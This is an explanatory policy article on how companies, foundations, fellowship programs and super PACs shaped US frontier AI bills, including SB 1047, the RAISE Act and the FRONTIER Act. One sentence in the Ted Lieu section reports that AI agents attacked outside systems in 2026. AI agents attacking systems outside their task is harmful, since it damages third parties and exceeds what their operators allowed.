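The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favored some goals over others. The counts reflect the informed opinions of a small group, so they show where experts suspect influence but don't measure how much effect each channel has. Not all influence is capture, since a company that points out an unworkable deadline may improve a bill for everyone.

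### Fellows in congressional offices

Outside groups also pay for people who work in government. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped create, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries (Lazzaro 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*).

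The three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would shift Congress's attention from bias and privacy to distant dangers. They also thought licensing would protect the largest developers. They pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

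Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals." He said Horizon didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, although applicants needn't hold any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied any financial motive and argued that rules for frontier models would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals.

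Senate offices said that senators made their own decisions and that senior aides supervised the fellows. That is probably true, but a fellow can still have a lot of influence by choosing which experts to call or which draft to show a busy aide. RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, was another route to Congress. One of its researchers wrote in April of that year that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said the money did not affect its recommendations.

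Politico reported in December 2023 that technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were also helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Anyone who objects to either this arrangement or the Horizon fellowships should object to both, or at least ask both for the same disclosures. Neither group of fellows has an obvious legislative victory. Congress never passed Blumenthal's licensing plan, and nobody has shown that the offices with Horizon fellows did less about present harms than similar offices without them.

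### The industry's 2024 campaign and Ted Lieu

By early 2024 a loose coalition led by IBM and Meta was lobbying against the catastrophic view of AI, joined by Nvidia, smaller AI companies, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The coalition presented AI as a business opportunity and argued that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China. IBM and Meta both released models that anyone could download, so they had a commercial reason to oppose licensing. They may also have been right to oppose it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners."

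Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who studied computer science, wrote in January 2023 that AI "freaks me out." In 2024, while co-chairing the House's AI task force, he told Politico that being scared of frontier models wasn't enough to justify legislation. He wanted to know what threat or harm Congress was trying to stop. By late 2026 he was sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down.

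Lieu had reasons to reconsider both times, apart from any influence the industry had on his first change of mind or safety campaigners had on his second. By 2024 millions of people had used ChatGPT for more than a year without a catastrophe, and in 2026 AI agents attacked outside systems. Someone who might later support a law could also reasonably have asked his 2024 question. A shutdown requirement at least addresses a specific danger, while general alarm about frontier models didn't identify one.

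The link to lobbying is clearer in Representative Jay Obernolte's case, though still unproven. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, he said in April 2024 that more members were questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous, and that licensing them was "the wrong path." Two years later he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would license outside assessors but not developers. The lobbying may have strengthened his objection to licensing, but he still wrote a federal safety bill.

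### SB 1047 from introduction to veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write and promote it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. The Action Fund's sister organization, the Center for AI Safety, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. Opponents also objected that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for safety and might gain customers from the bill. He gave up his stake in July 2024.

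Startups and developers of freely downloadable models complained that the bill could make them responsible for what other people did with their work. During the spring and early summer, Wiener limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train and clarified that developers did not have to be able to shut down copies outside their control.

On July 23, Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support the bill if they changed it. The Assembly's appropriations committee adopted amendments on August 15.

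| Subject | Before August 15 | After August 15 | What Anthropic had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator** | A new Frontier Model Division | No division, but a nine-member board | No new division |
| **Safety duty** | Give "reasonable assurance" that a model won't cause critical harm | Take reasonable care | Judge a developer's care by the quality of its safety plan |
| **Penalties before harm** | Attorney general could seek them | Only for an imminent threat, though courts could still order a company to stop | Much less enforcement before harm |
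| **False statements to the state** | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties only | A change that other critics wanted |
| **Cloud companies** | Must check who is buying enough computing power to train a covered model | No change | Remove the requirement |

Wiener said publicly that the amendments addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Given that statement, Anthropic's written request and the close match between the request and the amendments, it is reasonable to say that Anthropic's lobbying changed the bill. Anthropic didn't get everything it wanted. Other critics had made some of the same points, so it can't take sole credit for any change in the table.

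Removing the threat of perjury probably weakened public safety only slightly, because companies that lied would still have faced civil penalties. Limiting the penalties that could be imposed before any harm occurred was a bigger concession. A developer that ignored its safety plan but happened to cause no harm might have paid nothing, even though the same conduct could cause harm the next time.

Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill. The legislature passed it in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

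Nobody can say how much the companies contributed to the veto. Newsom wrote that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system made important decisions or handled sensitive data. Most of the corporate opponents had complained that the bill asked too much of large developers, so he was not simply repeating them. Earlier that month, however, he had made their argument at a technology conference, where he worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry. He could have had both reasons, and could also have been thinking of his party's leaders and his own national ambitions. He signed other AI bills that month that bothered the large developers much less, which fits the theory that the companies persuaded him, but also the theory that he thought this bill was worse than the others.

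### The RAISE Act after it passed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act, and technology trade groups urged her to veto it. In December she signed it on the condition that legislators would replace much of the text, which they did in March 2026. New York governors often negotiate changes this way.

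| Subject | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main test for coverage** | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over 10^26 training operations and over $500 million in revenue |
| **Dangerous models** | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, for a narrower set of incidents |
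| **Maximum penalty** | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Oversight** | Existing state agencies | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Most of the changes favored the industry. They removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, which was the bill's strongest provision, and cut the maximum penalty by 90 percent. But Hochul rejected trade groups' request to veto the bill. Supporters also kept a deadline much shorter than California's 15 days and gained an office that wasn't in the original bill.

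While Hochul was deciding, the super PAC network Leading the Future began a multimillion-dollar campaign against Bores, who was running for Congress. It called his bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that one of the network's committees spent $118,350 against him in one week, and that news of Hochul's plan to weaken the bill came shortly after the ads began. Leading the Future later supported the amended law but continued to oppose Bores.

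The order of events suggests pressure, but Hochul had at least two other reasons to want changes. California enacted SB 53 in September, after the RAISE Act passed, giving her a milder law to copy and an argument for applying the same rules to companies in both states. President Trump then issued his executive order against state AI laws on December 11, about a week before she signed the act. The ads were about a congressional primary in which she wasn't a candidate. A company's letter containing the new wording, or notes from a meeting where she agreed to the lower penalties, would be much better evidence of pressure than the timing of an advertisement.

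### What the lobbying reports count

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company (Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the third quarter of 2023, Anthropic had reported at least $50,000 and Meta $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Over those three years, Meta went from spending as much as 100 times what Anthropic did to spending less than three times as much.

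The filings by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, gives their combined total as about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia used a definition of lobbying from the tax code and the other two used the one in lobbying law. The tax definition can include lobbying of state governments, which makes the companies harder to compare, but the difference in definitions can't explain why the same three figures were given two different totals.

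Double counting is a likelier explanation. A company with its own lobbyists reports everything it spends, including fees to outside firms. Those firms report the same fees separately, so adding the two sets of reports counts the fees twice. The second-quarter figures support this explanation. The filings given in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) total $4.42 million. POGO says that spending rose 22 percent in the third quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.15 million. The gap between the two totals is therefore about $1.7 million in both quarters, as it would be if the companies were paying outside firms steady monthly fees. POGO hasn't confirmed the double counting, so $5.79 million is the safer figure.

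Neither total is good evidence of how the companies lobbied on frontier legislation. The reports list subjects, but a company needn't say how much it spent on each or which side it took. Anthropic's list for the quarter included children's online safety, chip exports and the cost of electricity for data centers. OpenAI's included oversight of AI safety, and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information (UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026)). The reports also omit most lobbying in Sacramento and Albany, where legislators were writing the frontier laws that passed.

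The 30 organizations that hired the most lobbyists to work on AI in 2025 were all companies or trade groups, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." He exaggerates, since Anthropic has supported some regulation and its allies spent heavily on the midterms, but his claim is more accurate for lobbying in general.

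### Two super PAC networks

Leading the Future, a political network that began in August 2025, wants one light-touch federal standard. Its rival, Public First, began a few months later and favors stricter rules. Public First has fought federal preemption of state laws, although its co-founder Brad Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could reasonably include some preemption. Campaign law lets both networks spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

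Most of the totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which relied partly on the groups' own numbers. The donor information comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), The Intercept's analysis of federal election records, and from *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
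|---|---|---|
| **Midterm spending** | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| **Prominent donors** | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million each in 2025 | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| **Alex Bores's primary** | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| **Congressional candidates who won** | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time | 10 of 17 |

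Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, which advertises on AI policy. Such nonprofits usually don't have to name their donors, so the public can't see everyone who pays for either side. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, their leaders and their investors to super PACs and nonprofits like these before the midterms. The report treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's money as parts of one industry effort, although the two networks spent millions opposing each other.

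The Bores race was the most expensive of these fights. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on it, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. NDTV Profit's figures come to $23 million, perhaps because they include spending that Sledge's analysis left out. Bores lost the June primary by a few thousand votes.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 1047 under an earlier name, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash nearly won him the seat (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). But Public First was also spending $15 million to promote him, so his rise can't be attributed to backlash alone. Leading the Future could equally claim that $8 million was enough to turn a narrow win into a narrow loss. Neither claim is strong, because the election can't be rerun to test it.

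Leading the Future's 41 wins are weak evidence of influence, because a group can win often by backing likely winners. For example, a group with no influence could expect about 43 wins from 48 candidates if 40 of them each had a 98 percent chance of winning and the other eight each had an even chance. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that in competitive races most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs went to losing candidates. One of the losers was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her campaign, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

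Such spending could also affect a bill without winning seats. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries partly because it thought it could shape candidates' approach to AI policy there, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. A legislator who saw $8 million spent on ads against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill. That would be a success for the network, but it would leave almost no trace because nobody records the bills that legislators were too nervous to introduce.

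There is some evidence against a strong deterrent effect. Illinois passed a frontier law with yearly audits in 2026, after the campaign against Bores began. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI discrimination law, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Candidates who support regulation now have a wealthy ally, which makes them harder to frighten but also gives Anthropic's circle more influence over what they propose. Members who owe their seats partly to Public First deserve the same scrutiny over bills Anthropic likes as members backed by Leading the Future do over bills OpenAI likes.

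By autumn both networks had become more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In September Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A third network, Guardrails Alliance, had entered the midterms in June to oppose Leading the Future. Its supporters included union members, AI safety researchers, OpenAI employees and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz (Arizona Capitol Times (2026)).

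### The White House accord

Companies can also respond to the threat of a law by promising to do voluntarily what it would require. On September 29, 2026, while Congress was considering several AI bills, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but no court can enforce it as a contract or a statute.

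A pledge like this can weaken the case for a bill. Busy legislators may decide that the companies have dealt with the problem, and an executive can tell a committee that a statutory audit would duplicate one already under way. Companies also control the terms of a pledge, and can choose a friendly auditor or withdraw when the promise becomes expensive. But a pledge can also make a law easier to pass. A developer that already pays for an audit has less reason to fight a bill requiring one, and legislators can hold it to its public promise.

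The aftermath of earlier pledges offers some support for the second possibility. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, including testing their models before release. Two years later California enacted SB 53 with the support of Anthropic, one of the seven. Congress passed nothing similar in that time, so the commitments may have eased some of the pressure on Congress to legislate while giving California a model to copy.

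The push for a federal law has continued since the 2026 accord. Representative Lori Trahan published her stronger outline of the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after the accord. Her committee could ask each company that signed the accord whether it would support making its promise about outside audits legally enforceable. If a company said no, the committee could ask why.
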